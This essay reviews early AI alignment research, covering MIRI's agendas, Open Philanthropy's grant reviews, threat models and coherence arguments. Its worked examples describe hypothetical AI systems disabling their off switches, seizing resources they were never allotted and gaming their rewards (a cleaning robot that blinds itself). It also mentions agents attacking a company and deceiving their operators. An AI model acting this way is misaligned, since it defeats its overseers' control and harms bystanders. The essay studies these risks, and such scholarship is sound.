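# Judging Early AI Alignment Research After the Picture of AI Risk Changed

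## Early alignment research and the utility-maximizing agent it studied

AI alignment is the study of how to build artificial intelligence systems that do what their operators intend, including systems more capable than their operators. Philosophers were writing about the problem by the early 2000s. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, published a technical research programme in 2014, and machine-learning researchers at Google and OpenAI followed with their own in 2016. Much of the work from those years was about an idealized agent that has an explicit goal and picks whatever action best serves that goal.

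The general-purpose systems that came next were language models, which learn by predicting text and have no written-down goal, so the idealized agent came to seem a poor guide to them. Opinion has begun to shift again since 2025, because developers now train language models intensively to complete tasks, and because of incidents such as the July 2026 attack by AI agents on the company Hugging Face. The early research can therefore be read either as misguided or as addressing a danger that receded and may return.

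### Expected utility and the paperclip example

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

$$EU(a)=\sum_{o} P(o\mid a)\,U(o)$$

Suppose an AI system runs a paperclip factory, and its utility function counts only the paperclips the factory makes. It can use the steel its owners allotted, which is certain to yield 1,000 paperclips, or seize steel from the hospital next door. Seizing the steel has a 30% chance of yielding 10,000 paperclips and a 70% chance that its owners notice and switch it off before it makes any. The expected utility is 1,000 for using the allotted steel and 0.3 × 10,000 + 0.7 × 0 = 3,000 for seizing the hospital's. An *explicit utility maximizer* is an agent that represents a utility function and chooses the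 action with the highest expected utility. Such an agent would seize the hospital's steel, since its utility function doesn't count harm to the hospital.

If the system disables its off switch first, and this raises its chance of success to 90%, its expected utility rises to 9,000. Staying switched on is then worth 6,000 clips to the system, even though nobody gave it the goal of staying on. The three options would rank the same if the system were building bridges instead of making paperclips. This is *instrumental convergence*, the claim that very different goals favour the same intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources and continuing to operate.

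The paperclip example comes from Bostrom (2003), *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He imagined a well-meaning team of programmers making a big mistake in the goal system of a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field. Its top goal is to make paperclips, so it converts the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and it resists every attempt to change the goal. Bostrom was not predicting this outcome. The entry *paperclip maximizer* (2022) explains that the example uses paperclips because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because the goal carries so little emotional weight.

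Capping the goal does not obviously help. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) retells a version of the paperclip thought experiment in which the system must make exactly one million clips. It makes them, but because it can never be fully certain of its count, it ends up converting the solar system into equipment for counting paperclips. As before, if success is worth 1 and failure 0, raising the probability of a correct count from 0.999 to 0.9999 is a gain, and nothing in the function offsets it.

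### The parts of a threat model

A *threat model* is an account of which kind of AI system could cause catastrophe, by what route and under what conditions. *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, an undated set of slides giving Rohin Shah's personal views while he was at DeepMind, splits a threat model into a development model (how people come to build the powerful system) and a risk model (how that system leads to disaster). *Clarifying AI X-risk*, a November 2022 review by DeepMind's safety team, divides the risk model further into the technical cause of the bad behaviour and the path from there to catastrophe. Adding speed gives four parts to look for: the type of system, the source of the bad goal, the route to harm, and how fast it happens.

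Bostrom's paper contains all four. The system is a superintelligence built around a single top goal. Its designers give it a bad goal by mistake, and it causes harm by taking resources and blocking interference. Roughly human-level AI might become superintelligent within days.

Bostrom argued that an agent with top goal X will not rationally turn itself into an agent that wants Y, since doing so would make X less likely. He offered this as reassurance that a system that starts out friendly would stay friendly. But he restricted the argument to systems with a "definite, declarative goal-structure", a condition that later readers often drop. He allowed that human beings may have no top goal at all, and he called this reassurance a good reason to build superintelligence with an explicit goal structure. The explicit maximizer was therefore partly a design he recommended, which makes it awkward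 to judge as a forecast.

Shah's slides identify a different weakness in the utility-maximizer threat model, which is that it lacks a development model, an account of how such a system would be built. Shah drew question marks where that account should be. The threat model does have a risk model, since a plan for almost any goal involves gaining power, surviving and acquiring resources. He could list remedies (mild optimization, learning the goal from human behaviour) but could not say how likely real systems were to fit the description. For deep reinforcement learning and language models he found the reverse, a plausible way to build the system but no worked-out account of how it would go wrong.

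### Two bodies of research before 2018

*Agent foundations* is mathematical and philosophical research on idealized reasoning and choice, done mainly at MIRI. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) sets out its problems. One concerns decision theory. An agent following the recipe above considers each action, works out what would happen if it took that action, and chooses the one with the highest expected utility. But a deterministic program will take exactly one action, so what "would happen" if it took another has no obvious meaning. If such a program plays the prisoner's dilemma (a game where each player gains by betraying the other, though both do better if neither does) against an exact copy of itself, standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed and so favors betrayal, even though the copy is bound to make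 the same move. Another problem is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already knows. A reasoner might know exactly how a machine is built and still be unable to work out where a ball dropped into it will come out, but textbook probability theory assumes that the reasoner already knows. *Corrigibility* is the property of an AI system that accepts correction and shutdown by its operators. A toy version of the problem is to find preferences under which an agent shuts down when someone presses a button but has no incentive to cause or prevent the press. Value specification is the problem of giving the system the right goal. A system trained on examples of happy people labelled "good" might learn to value humanoid dolls that mimic happiness. Even a system that understood what its operators meant might not pursue it, just as people use contraceptives despite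 knowing what natural selection "intended" sex for.

Soares and Fallenstein did not expect anyone to build the ideal agent directly. They compared the problem to computer chess, where searching the full tree of moves is impractical, but the idea of such a search gives engineers the concepts they need to judge shortcuts. They wanted a similar idealized method for general intelligence before anyone built practical approximations of it.

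The other body of work grew out of *reinforcement learning*, training that makes behaviour more likely when it earns reward. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) used a fictional office-cleaning robot to present five problems that researchers could start experimenting on immediately. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess may disable its own vision, which is an example of *specification gaming*, or satisfying an objective as written but not as its designers intended. It may also knock over a vase because the direct path is faster. Adding a penalty for breaking vases would not prevent other damage that nobody thought to list, and penalizing every change to the room would make the robot resist changes made by other people. The remaining problems were supervising a system when frequent human checks are impractical, letting it explore without doing irreparable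 damage, and keeping it reliable in surroundings unlike those of its training. Amodei and colleagues set superintelligence aside because they thought discussing it invited imprecise speculation.

A reinforcement learner need not be an explicit utility maximizer. Reward shapes the system from outside, and the system may end up with a bundle of habits and no represented goal. Still, the two literatures overlapped in several places. Soares and Fallenstein had warned that an agent scored on its observations would tend to seize control of its observation channel, which is a more abstract version of the cleaning robot's trick. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced that the institute would now split its time about evenly between a new agenda on machine-learning systems and its older one. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) cites both traditions as its basis when it poses the problem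 of creating agents that behave "in accordance with the user's intentions".

### Text predictors, then agents

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) dates the first change to about 2019, when language models trained on unlabelled text went from being a specialty within language processing to being the usual starting point for work in the field. Such a model learns to predict missing or upcoming words. At sufficient scale, it also picks up abilities that nobody trained it for. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, could do many tasks passably from a plain-language description. Developers then collected human feedback on the models' outputs and used reinforcement learning to shift the models towards what people preferred. Work on these systems fit naturally into *prosaic alignment*, which is research on aligning advanced AI built by scaling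 up known machine-learning methods.

Nobody writes a utility function for such a model, so researchers needed a different explanation of where a bad goal comes from. Bommasani and colleagues suggested the training data as one source. A model that learns to predict text in which people argue and persuade may learn to do the same. A robot trained on videos of humans might try to knock out its operator if the videos include boxing. They also described how many critical services could adapt the same model and fail together, a danger that requires no scheming agent. They wrote that reinforcement learning had been a dominant focus of AI safety for a decade, and that ideas such as value alignment and corrigibility needed careful rethinking for the new systems.

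The picture of AI risk changed less than it seemed to. In 2022, DeepMind's team considered how misaligned AI would most likely cause an existential catastrophe, if it did cause one. They described a scaled-up foundation model tuned on human feedback. Its bad goal came from specification gaming and, somewhat more, from goal misgeneralization, where a system in unfamiliar circumstances keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something its designers did not intend. But the system still caused harm in the old way, by weighing plans by their outcomes, seeking power because power serves its goal, and deceiving the people watching it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) likewise rests on the idea that agents with problematic objectives would have instrumental reasons to seek power over humans. A companion survey from DeepMind's team, *Threat Model Literature Review*, says an argument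 of this type has "stood the test of time" because the team had worried about power-seeking ten years earlier and still did. This is weak support, since people can keep a worry for ten years without finding better grounds for it.

From about 2024, developers added a second, heavier round of reinforcement learning. According to AI Frontiers, reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 first learn to imitate text. They then produce long chains of reasoning, and training reinforces the chains that reach correct answers in subjects such as mathematics, where a computer can check them. Developers extended this training to multi-step tasks that use software tools, which turned the text predictors into agents. The method resembles the one behind AlphaZero, a board-game program whose strategies can look alien to human players. AI Frontiers' guest commentators thought that imitation had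 made the first language models behave more like humans, and that optimization might move their successors back towards what the classic arguments described. They inferred this from the training method and offered no measurements of goal pursuit. In the same May 2025 piece, they still found it hard to imagine the next generation of chatbots consuming the world to recount a pile of paperclips.

### Relevance, quality and four possible verdicts

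These shifts are cases of *threat-model drift*, change over time in the threat model that most of a field treats as central. Drift makes it hard to reach a *retrospective verdict*, a later judgment on whether a past line of research was worth pursuing. For example, readers in different years could judge the same proofs in a 2015 paper on the shutdown problem differently. A reader in 2016 who expects future AI to be a goal-driven agent would find the paper important. A reader in 2022 who has a chatbot in mind would find it quaint, and a reader in 2026 who worries about agents escaping their test environments would find it prescient.

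How relevant a paper seems depends on both its quality and its match with the current threat model, so readers can mistake a change in the match for evidence about the quality. Drift in the threat model is therefore a *confound*, a factor that affects a measured result without being what one means to measure. If the neglect of agent foundations in 2022 was only weak evidence about its quality, so is its revival in 2026. Two biases make the problem worse. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once one knows it, and *outcome bias* is the tendency to rate a decision by how it turned out instead of by what people knew when they made it.

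Choosing the right threat model is arguably part of doing good research, so how well a paper's threat model matched later systems can count towards its quality. A researcher who ignored plain signs of which systems were coming deserves a lower mark. But that judgment should rest on the evidence available at the time, so the mark should not change each time the technology changes. Whether anyone in 2014 could have foreseen the language models of 2020 is a question for the historical record.

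Much of the disagreement about early alignment research comes from failing to distinguish four verdicts that need different evidence. Some of these verdicts can be true at once, and different ones may apply to different projects within the same programme.

One possible criticism is that the threat model was unsound, either because the reasoning fails even for the systems it describes or because there was never good reason to expect capable AI to take that form. Much of this dispute concerns the *coherence argument*, which holds that an agent that avoids exploitable choices must act as if it maximized expected utility. The argument supports the expectation that sufficiently powerful AI systems will look like expected utility maximizers. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* lists Shah's disbelief in this among his differences with MIRI. The dispute has to be settled mostly by theory,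 because a chatbot's mild behavior cannot refute a claim about what maximizers would do.

A milder judgment is that the threat model was sound but applied only to systems that did not come first. Bostrom's explicit "if" invites this reading, which one can test by comparing the stated conditions with the systems engineers actually build. But even if every conditional statement in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* is true, early writers could still have been overconfident about how likely the conditions were. *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms*, an undated essay by a reader of the book, makes this criticism. Bostrom had pictured a programmer giving an AI a formal criterion of success; the essayist points out that one can now ask a language model for code in ordinary English and usually get what one meant. The essay leaves open whether future systems will be maximizers,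 but argues that early writers gave the idea too much probability because they could hardly picture general intelligence in any other form.

The threat model may also have been right even though the research made little progress on it. That criticism would still apply if goal-driven agents returned. Soares and Fallenstein themselves reported in 2014 that a formal account of corrigibility "remains elusive" and that the best available technique was a partial solution. Progress is hard to count, though, because some of the results are negative. Marcus Hutter and colleagues had defined a desirable way to assign starting probabilities to logical sentences, and Will Sawin and Abram Demski then proved that no computable procedure can approximate it. Whether ruling out an approach counts as progress depends on whether anyone would otherwise have pursued it.

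Finally, the research may have been useful regardless of what kind of AI was eventually built. Soares and Fallenstein looked for problems that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would raise, and Amodei and colleagues expected issues like theirs to arise in kinds of AI they had not discussed. Later reuse of the research would be evidence of this, and some is easy to find. Specification gaming, for example, is one of the two technical causes in the DeepMind team's 2022 scheme, long after the cleaning-robot example. But later researchers may borrow a term such as "corrigibility" without using any theorem or method from the early work, in which case that work named their problem but did not help solve it.

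## What researchers and funders wrote before 2018

Documents written before 2018 are the best evidence of what early alignment researchers could have foreseen, because the writers did not know which AI systems would come next. They include MIRI's research plans and responses from critics who read the work closely and told MIRI, years before GPT-3, that they expected a different kind of AI.

### The 2014 agenda

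MIRI published its first research agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, in December 2014 and later revised and retitled it. In the original version, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) named three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specifying beneficial goals, and getting the agent to cooperate while its programmers fix their mistakes. All three presuppose a system with goals, but the agenda's six research topics differ a great deal in what else they assume about the system.

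| Topic | Open problem | What it assumes about the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world models | How a system can learn about a world that contains the system itself, and locate its goal inside its model of that world | The learning problem applies to any learner that runs on physical hardware. The goal problem needs a goal about the world, as opposed to a reward signal |
| Decision theory | What "would happen" if a program did something that it will not in fact do | The system chooses by comparing the consequences of its actions |
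| Logical uncertainty | How to assign probabilities to facts that take too long to work out | Very little: any reasoner with limited computing time faces this |
| Vingean reflection | How a system can trust a successor that is smarter than it is | The system designs successors or rewrites itself |
| Error tolerance | How to make a system accept correction | The system has preferences it would otherwise protect. One version of the problem needs an explicit utility function |
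| Value learning | How a system can learn goals from examples and notice what the examples leave open | The system learns from data |

The problem of Vingean reflection rests on several assumptions. Suppose a program will replace itself with an improved version only if it can prove that the new version is safe. The new version will act on whatever it proves, so the old one must show that those proofs can be trusted. It could try to argue that the new version uses the same logic, that this logic is sound, and that the new version's proofs are therefore sound. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out, because a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The program can certify a successor that uses a weaker logic, but then each generation's logic has to be weaker than the last. The difficulty arises for a system that designs its successors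 and vets them by formal proof. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that it might look like an artifact of formal logic, because practical agents would have to reason with probabilities, but they replied that many of the same obstacles had appeared in early probabilistic logics.

Soares and Fallenstein assumed much less when they argued for doing theory at all. They described a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary search program, asked to design an oscillator on a real circuit board, turned the board's tracks into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Tests on a simulated board would have missed this, because nobody would have thought to simulate radio reception. They concluded that testing alone could not show that a powerful search process was safe. That argument applies to any strong optimizer, whether or not it represents a utility function.

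Soares and Fallenstein also did not predict that developers would follow their theory. They thought poorly understood heuristics might be enough to produce smarter-than-human systems "that work for reasons we don't quite understand". They wanted the theory first because they thought such systems would probably not be aligned.

Soares and Fallenstein's original agenda had a short subsection titled "What If This Work is Irrelevant?". They answered that all early work runs this risk, and that starting now is better than trying to produce the whole theory at the last minute. This is a reasonable defence of starting early, but it doesn't help anyone choose between this theory and other early research. The revised agenda no longer had the subsection, and its claims were broader. Soares and Fallenstein had first promised a better understanding of the problems faced by "an intelligent system embedded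 within reality", but in the revision they wrote of problems faced by "almost any sufficiently advanced AI system".

### The Jupiter-sized computer

In the essay *MIRI's Approach* (MIRI, 2015), Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, defended that generality. MIRI found its research problems by asking what it would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. One example was what program to run on a computer the size of Jupiter to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible.

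The essay compares this with a task that programmers do know how to solve by brute force. In that task, an indestructible box sends out observations and a score, and a program tries to get the highest score it can. With unlimited computing power, the program can treat every possible computer program, up to some length, as a hypothesis about the box. It discards the hypotheses that contradict its observations, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the actions that the remaining hypotheses predict will score highest. It never needs to know what goes on inside a hypothesis, because its only goal is a high score. The box has to be indestructible because otherwise the best plan would probably be to tamper with the score. MIRI put computer vision and conversation in this group of problems, which it considered solved in principle but hard in practice.

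The diamond problem is different because the program's environment doesn't give it a score for diamonds. The program has to count the correctly bonded carbon atoms in its own model of the world. It must also keep pursuing the same goal if its model changes because it discovers that atoms are made of smaller things. Nobody knew how to write such a program, even with unlimited computing power. MIRI worked on problems of this kind and claimed that solutions would make future AI systems safer "regardless of their architecture". Soares acknowledged that this claim was the controversial part.

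The claim holds better for some problems than for others. The essay assumes that a capable system does something like modelling the world, predicting the results of its plans and ranking them, which is plausible for any system that can steer the future. But the diamond problem also assumes that builders need to give the system a goal about the world itself. A developer who trains a system on reward or human approval can skip this problem. MIRI knew this and replied in a note that a reward signal controlled by a much less intelligent supervisor would not always produce correct behaviour. The importance of the diamond problem therefore depends on a view about what safety will eventually require, and the problem could remain important even if no developer ever tried to solve it.

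The historical argument in the essay is weaker. Claude Shannon described in 1950 how a computer could in principle play perfect chess, and a practical program beat the world champion 46 years later. Turing, Church and Kolmogorov also built theories that proved useful long afterwards. These are all successes, and the essay does not count the foundational programmes that engineers bypassed. The examples show that theory can precede practice by decades, but they are little evidence of how often it does.

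### The machine-learning agenda of 2016

MIRI's second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, started instead from existing machine-learning methods. Taylor (2016) and her colleagues asked what could go wrong with advanced systems descended from those methods. They set out eight research areas, some aimed at giving a system the right objective and others at limiting the damage when the objective is slightly wrong. Informed oversight, for example, is the problem of helping a human judge the work of a more capable system. Mild optimization is the problem of getting a system to stop at a good enough result rather than pursue the highest possible score.

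These problems require a trained system and a training objective, so they depend more on machine learning than the 2014 topics do and less on an explicit utility function. Machine-learning researchers outside MIRI were already interested in many of them. MIRI considered AI built from ordinary machine learning in its second agenda, in 2016, so the simplest version of the complaint against it, that it never did, is wrong. However, it had very little experience to draw on. According to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, Jessica Taylor was the only member of MIRI's staff with much hands-on machine-learning background, and she had joined recently.

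### Tool AI and prosaic AI

The best-known early objection came from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and later executive director of Open Philanthropy. In 2012 he argued that MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, had neglected the difference between an agent and a tool. Google Maps finds the best route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. A far more capable system could work the same way, calculating which action best meets some criterion and letting people decide whether to take it. If so, much of the danger in MIRI's threat model came from building agents, which developers didn't have to do.

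The objection came up again in 2016, when a reviewer of MIRI's papers remarked that developers might create tools that are not agents. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, replied that the distinction had little bearing on whether the research was useful. He had a good case for logical uncertainty, since a planning tool also has to estimate the results of calculations it can't finish. The reply works less well for corrigibility, because there is no evident reason why a program that only displays a route would stop its owner from closing it.

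Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, raised a different challenge in his 2016 essay "Prosaic AI Alignment". He suggested that developers might build general AI by scaling up methods much like the existing ones, without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He argued that researchers could study this case right away, because the methods already existed, and that it deserved priority because such systems might arrive soon and leave little time to prepare. Like the MIRI agendas, this was a bet under uncertainty, but the essay had described the route developers later took as a serious possibility in 2016 and proposed a research strategy for it.

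### Open Philanthropy's review and its two grants

Open Philanthropy made the most thorough assessment of the period when it was deciding how much money to give MIRI. It asked MIRI for its most noteworthy recent work and received five papers and results from the previous 18 months, all from the agent foundations agenda. Four were about logical uncertainty, and one was about systems that reason about their own reasoning. The four technical advisers were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student were the outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and the advisers and staff then met for a full day.

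Open Philanthropy judged that MIRI had made relatively limited progress and, more tentatively, that its agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research the funder might support. Reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy summed up the reviewed output as roughly what one might expect from an intelligent graduate student working unsupervised for one to three years. There was also a strong consensus that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI (AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution) came within 20 years through deep learning.

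The advisers thought MIRI's work would be unlikely to matter if deep learning led to advanced AI within 20 years, but they did not say that it would. Their judgment still bears directly on whether the mismatch between agent foundations and later systems was foreseeable, because it shows that several well-informed people had foreseen it and told MIRI.

Some of the individual ratings appear in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). The paper that impressed reviewers most, by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, addressed how a program can check its own successors. It used a theorem prover, software for building and checking mathematical proofs, to construct a stack of reasoners, each able to verify the one below it. The user's starting assumptions limit the height of the stack. The outside reviewer called the results an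 important milestone and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately, but noted that the paper did not apply the method to any actual self-updating program.

Two of Open Philanthropy's advisers then disagreed about the same paper's relevance to AI safety. One rated it about as promising as other safety research proposals. This adviser found its assumptions about future AI somewhat less plausible than those behind other safety work, but thought the case for its relevance, given those assumptions, was considerably stronger. The other found it less promising than the usual safety proposal, but called it the most technically impressive MIRI work they knew of. This adviser expected AI systems to reason by rules of thumb and to use logic only when it helped.

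These reviews show that careful readers could separate quality from relevance without hindsight. The first adviser also thought it likely that developers would have to train systems to reason well, and that the reliability of those systems would "ultimately [be] an empirical question", a forecast that looks good today.

Soares accepted much of this. He wrote that building practical AI systems out of theorem provers was "in no way the goal" and that advanced AI would almost certainly not be logic-based. MIRI used logic because mathematics had no better tool for stating claims such as "this program outputs 7". He also agreed that people would not, by default, have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reasoned. By his account, he and the advisers disagreed mainly about two other things. He thought it would be very hard to align such a system without that understanding,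 and he was more hopeful than they were that basic research could change which kind of AI arrived first.

When MIRI (2016) announced the grant, it published Soares's view that the criticisms were generally reasonable and mostly matched what he had predicted with low confidence. MIRI had also told Open Philanthropy beforehand that reviewers would probably not be impressed without a lot more discussion, whether or not the work had made substantial progress. If that was true, the poor reviews were weak evidence of poor work. But outsiders also had no quick way to tell whether the work had made progress, which is a problem for a research programme seeking funding.

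Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years that would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. It made the grant partly because it doubted its own assessment of the research. Few people were qualified to assess the work, and Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic adviser. Open Philanthropy also wanted some researchers in the field to concentrate on how standard approaches could fail, and it wanted to recognize MIRI's early writing on the value alignment problem, which went back to at least 2001. The size of the grant is therefore a poor measure of its opinion of the technical research.

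A year later, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the first grant's yearly amount. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017), dated October 16, adds that the first grant had been small partly because a large one might have signalled too strong an endorsement when the funder had made few other grants in the area. By 2017 it had made more, and that worry had faded. A respected machine-learning researcher had also given Open Philanthropy a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. Open Philanthropy stayed sceptical overall but now thought there was a real chance that the research would be extremely valuable. Neither reason for the increase concerned the kind of AI that developers were likely to build.

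Between the two grants, Dewey published his own assessment of *highly reliable agent design*, MIRI's name for the first four topics of the 2014 agenda. He thought the work probably would not apply to the advanced AI systems people eventually built, noted that few AI researchers supported it, and saw more promise in training systems to learn how to reason from people. He presented this as his current thinking. Like the other critics, he took the threat seriously but doubted that this research would help.

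### Blueprint, forecast or simplified model?

The critics and MIRI often seemed to be discussing different things, because readers could take the utility maximizer as a machine that somebody should build, a prediction about what advanced AI would be like, or a simplified case for finding out what researchers didn't understand.

Documents from the period mostly support the third reading of the technical research. MIRI wrote in 2015 that the point of a formal solution "is not to run the resulting algorithms". Soares wrote a year later that MIRI usually chose research directions by imagining that it was trying to design an aligned system and looking for obstacles it could not overcome even in principle, rather than by working backwards from imagined disasters.

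Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, made the same point in "The Rocket Alignment Problem" (2018), a dialogue set in a world that wants to reach the moon but has no theory of orbits. The researchers in it study a cannonball fired so fast that it circles the Earth. Nobody plans to travel by cannonball, but the researchers can't yet explain even that simple case. MIRI had given the same explanation for its work in 2015, so the dialogue probably isn't an excuse made up after critics complained. But it doesn't answer the critics' main objection. Studying cannonballs helps with rockets because both obey the same laws of motion, and the critics disputed whether an ideal reasoner and a trained neural network have that much in common.

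The agendas also forecast how superintelligent agents would behave. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that such agents would by default have incentives to acquire resources that humanity is using, to deceive their operators and to resist changes. They based this on instrumental convergence. The forecast depends on advanced AI having stable goals, which they did not argue for at any length.

Some evidence also supports the blueprint reading, although nobody at MIRI proposed building the diamond maximizer. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an agent architecture that is "alignable in the first place", and Soares hoped basic research could influence which kind of AI came first. So MIRI was partly trying to change what people would build, and the later success of a different architecture counts against its strategy more than against its mathematics.

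The surviving documents are a small and selected sample, so it is harder to establish how far those ambitions went. MIRI had three researchers when it published its 2015 essay with a fundraising appeal attached. Open Philanthropy let MIRI's staff read the grant page before publication and left out the details of its evaluation. Only three of Open Philanthropy's four advisers let it publish their reviews, and MIRI initially asked it to keep the logical induction result confidential. Even well-placed critics complained that they couldn't see MIRI's reasoning. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Karnofsky opened the meeting by saying that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often thought MIRI's strategy was bad, but that he didn't really know what MIRI was doing or why.

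Partly because of these gaps, people were still arguing about MIRI's plans in 2026. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had written a history of the field that praised the clarity of its early thinkers. Wei Dai, who had criticized MIRI's plans since 2004, objected that for years MIRI had planned to build a self-improving "Friendly AI" with a small team and perhaps a single philosopher. He said that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, Open Philanthropy would have been funding that attempt. Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. He added that the plan would fail gracefully anyway, because its first step was to solve the theory, and a team that never solved it would never build anything.

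The evidence for 2013 favours Dai. Yudkowsky said at the meeting with Karnofsky that civilization was not handling the problem and that MIRI's mission was to handle it, though not necessarily in-house. MIRI's mission statement, adopted that year, included building a smarter-than-human system itself "as necessary". The evidence for 2016 is thin and secondhand. Dai could point only to the lack of a clear retraction and to what a former MIRI researcher had told him about recruiting for a serious push towards advanced AI. He also accepted that MIRI was by then moving from an AI that would shape the whole future to a more limited one that would carry out a single decisive task. Ngo's point about failing gracefully fits the 2014 agenda, in which Soares and Fallenstein insisted that theory come first, but it doesn't cover the case Dai feared most, where a small team wrongly believes it has solved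 the theory.

How to judge MIRI's early research depends partly on what MIRI meant to do with it. If MIRI meant only to supply concepts to whoever built advanced AI, the main question is whether those concepts would apply to the systems other people built. If it meant to build the first such system itself, it was also betting that a careful group could do so before everyone else. In 2016 MIRI had a budget of about $2 million a year, and Soares told Open Philanthropy that with twice that budget it would employ nine core researchers. Even without knowing about language models, a critic could have considered that bet unlikely to succeed.

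## Theoretical arguments that capable AI will maximize utility

Soares and Fallenstein's forecast that superintelligent agents would gather resources and resist correction largely assumed that those agents would have stable goals. Other early writers used the coherence argument to explain why a capable system would have stable goals whatever its builders intended. They argued that a system that does not maximize expected utility wastes things it values. If that reasoning contains a mistake, a careful reader could have found it at the time, so it would count against the early threat model regardless of which systems came later.

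### From consistent choices to instrumental drives

The mathematics behind the argument is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns an agent that chooses among lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities, and it has four axioms:

- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
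- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: mixing the same third option into both sides doesn't change a preference. An agent that prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin flip between tea and water to a coin flip between coffee and water.
- *Continuity*: no outcome is so good or so bad that probabilities stop mattering. If X beats Y and Y beats Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

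An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when one can assign a number, called a utility, to every outcome so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The theorem doesn't show why an agent should obey the axioms. Early writers on AI risk argued that it should by appealing to the *money pump*, a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off by its own standards.

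Suppose an AI system rents warehouse space for a company. It prefers Antwerp to Bremen, Bremen to Calais, and Calais to Antwerp, and it will pay $1 to swap a lease for one it prefers. It starts with a lease in Antwerp and $100. A trader offers it Calais for Antwerp, then Bremen for Calais, then Antwerp for Bremen. After three swaps the system is back in Antwerp with $97, and after 99 swaps it has $1 left. No utility function fits these preferences, because Antwerp would need a higher number than Bremen, Bremen than Calais, and Calais than Antwerp. If the system reverses one of the three preferences, the trader can no longer take its money this way.

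Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, turned this into a forecast about "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design". He argued that a system with goals benefits from understanding and improving itself, and that a self-improving system will want to make its goals precise. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), a version of the argument from Omohundro's site, gives the example of a chess program that must also play checkers. To choose between the games, the program needs a common scale for valuing wins. Suppose a win at chess is worth 1 and a win at checkers 0.6, and the program expects to win 50% of chess games and 90% of checkers games. The expected value of a game is then 0.5 for chess and 0.54 for checkers, so the program plays checkers. A utility function extends that scale to everything the system might do.

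Omohundro then argued that the system would try to act as a rational economic agent, since inconsistent choices waste resources. An agent that maximizes a utility function has reasons to protect the function from modification, to avoid destruction, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they would be present unless designers explicitly counteracted them. He allowed for exceptions. According to the abstract posted by Self-Aware Systems (2007), "almost all systems" protect their utility functions, but some would want to change theirs.

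### Any behaviour maximizes some utility function

Shah's objection, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), is that the conclusion of the coherence argument is true of every possible system and so predicts nothing. Take any system and write down its policy, the complete list of what it does after every possible history. Then define a utility function that awards a point whenever the system follows its list:

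$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after history } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A robot that only twitches counts as an expected utility maximizer if it scores a point for every twitch and no other behaviour scores more per step. It has no use for money, steel or an intact off switch. However, this scoring would give the robot a reason to avoid breaking down, since a longer life means more twitches. Setting its utility permanently to zero after it first departs from its list of twitches removes that incentive, because any step to protect itself would be a departure.

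The theorem rules out more behavior if the outcomes are states of the world instead of whole histories. If the warehouse system cares only about which lease it holds and how much money it has, three swaps cost it $3 for nothing, but if it cares about the sequence of trades, it may have bought the sequence it wanted. John Wentworth and David Lorell made the assumption explicit in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), where the agent cares only about the state of the world at some final time. Even under that assumption, an agent that values all final states equally can do anything without being inconsistent.

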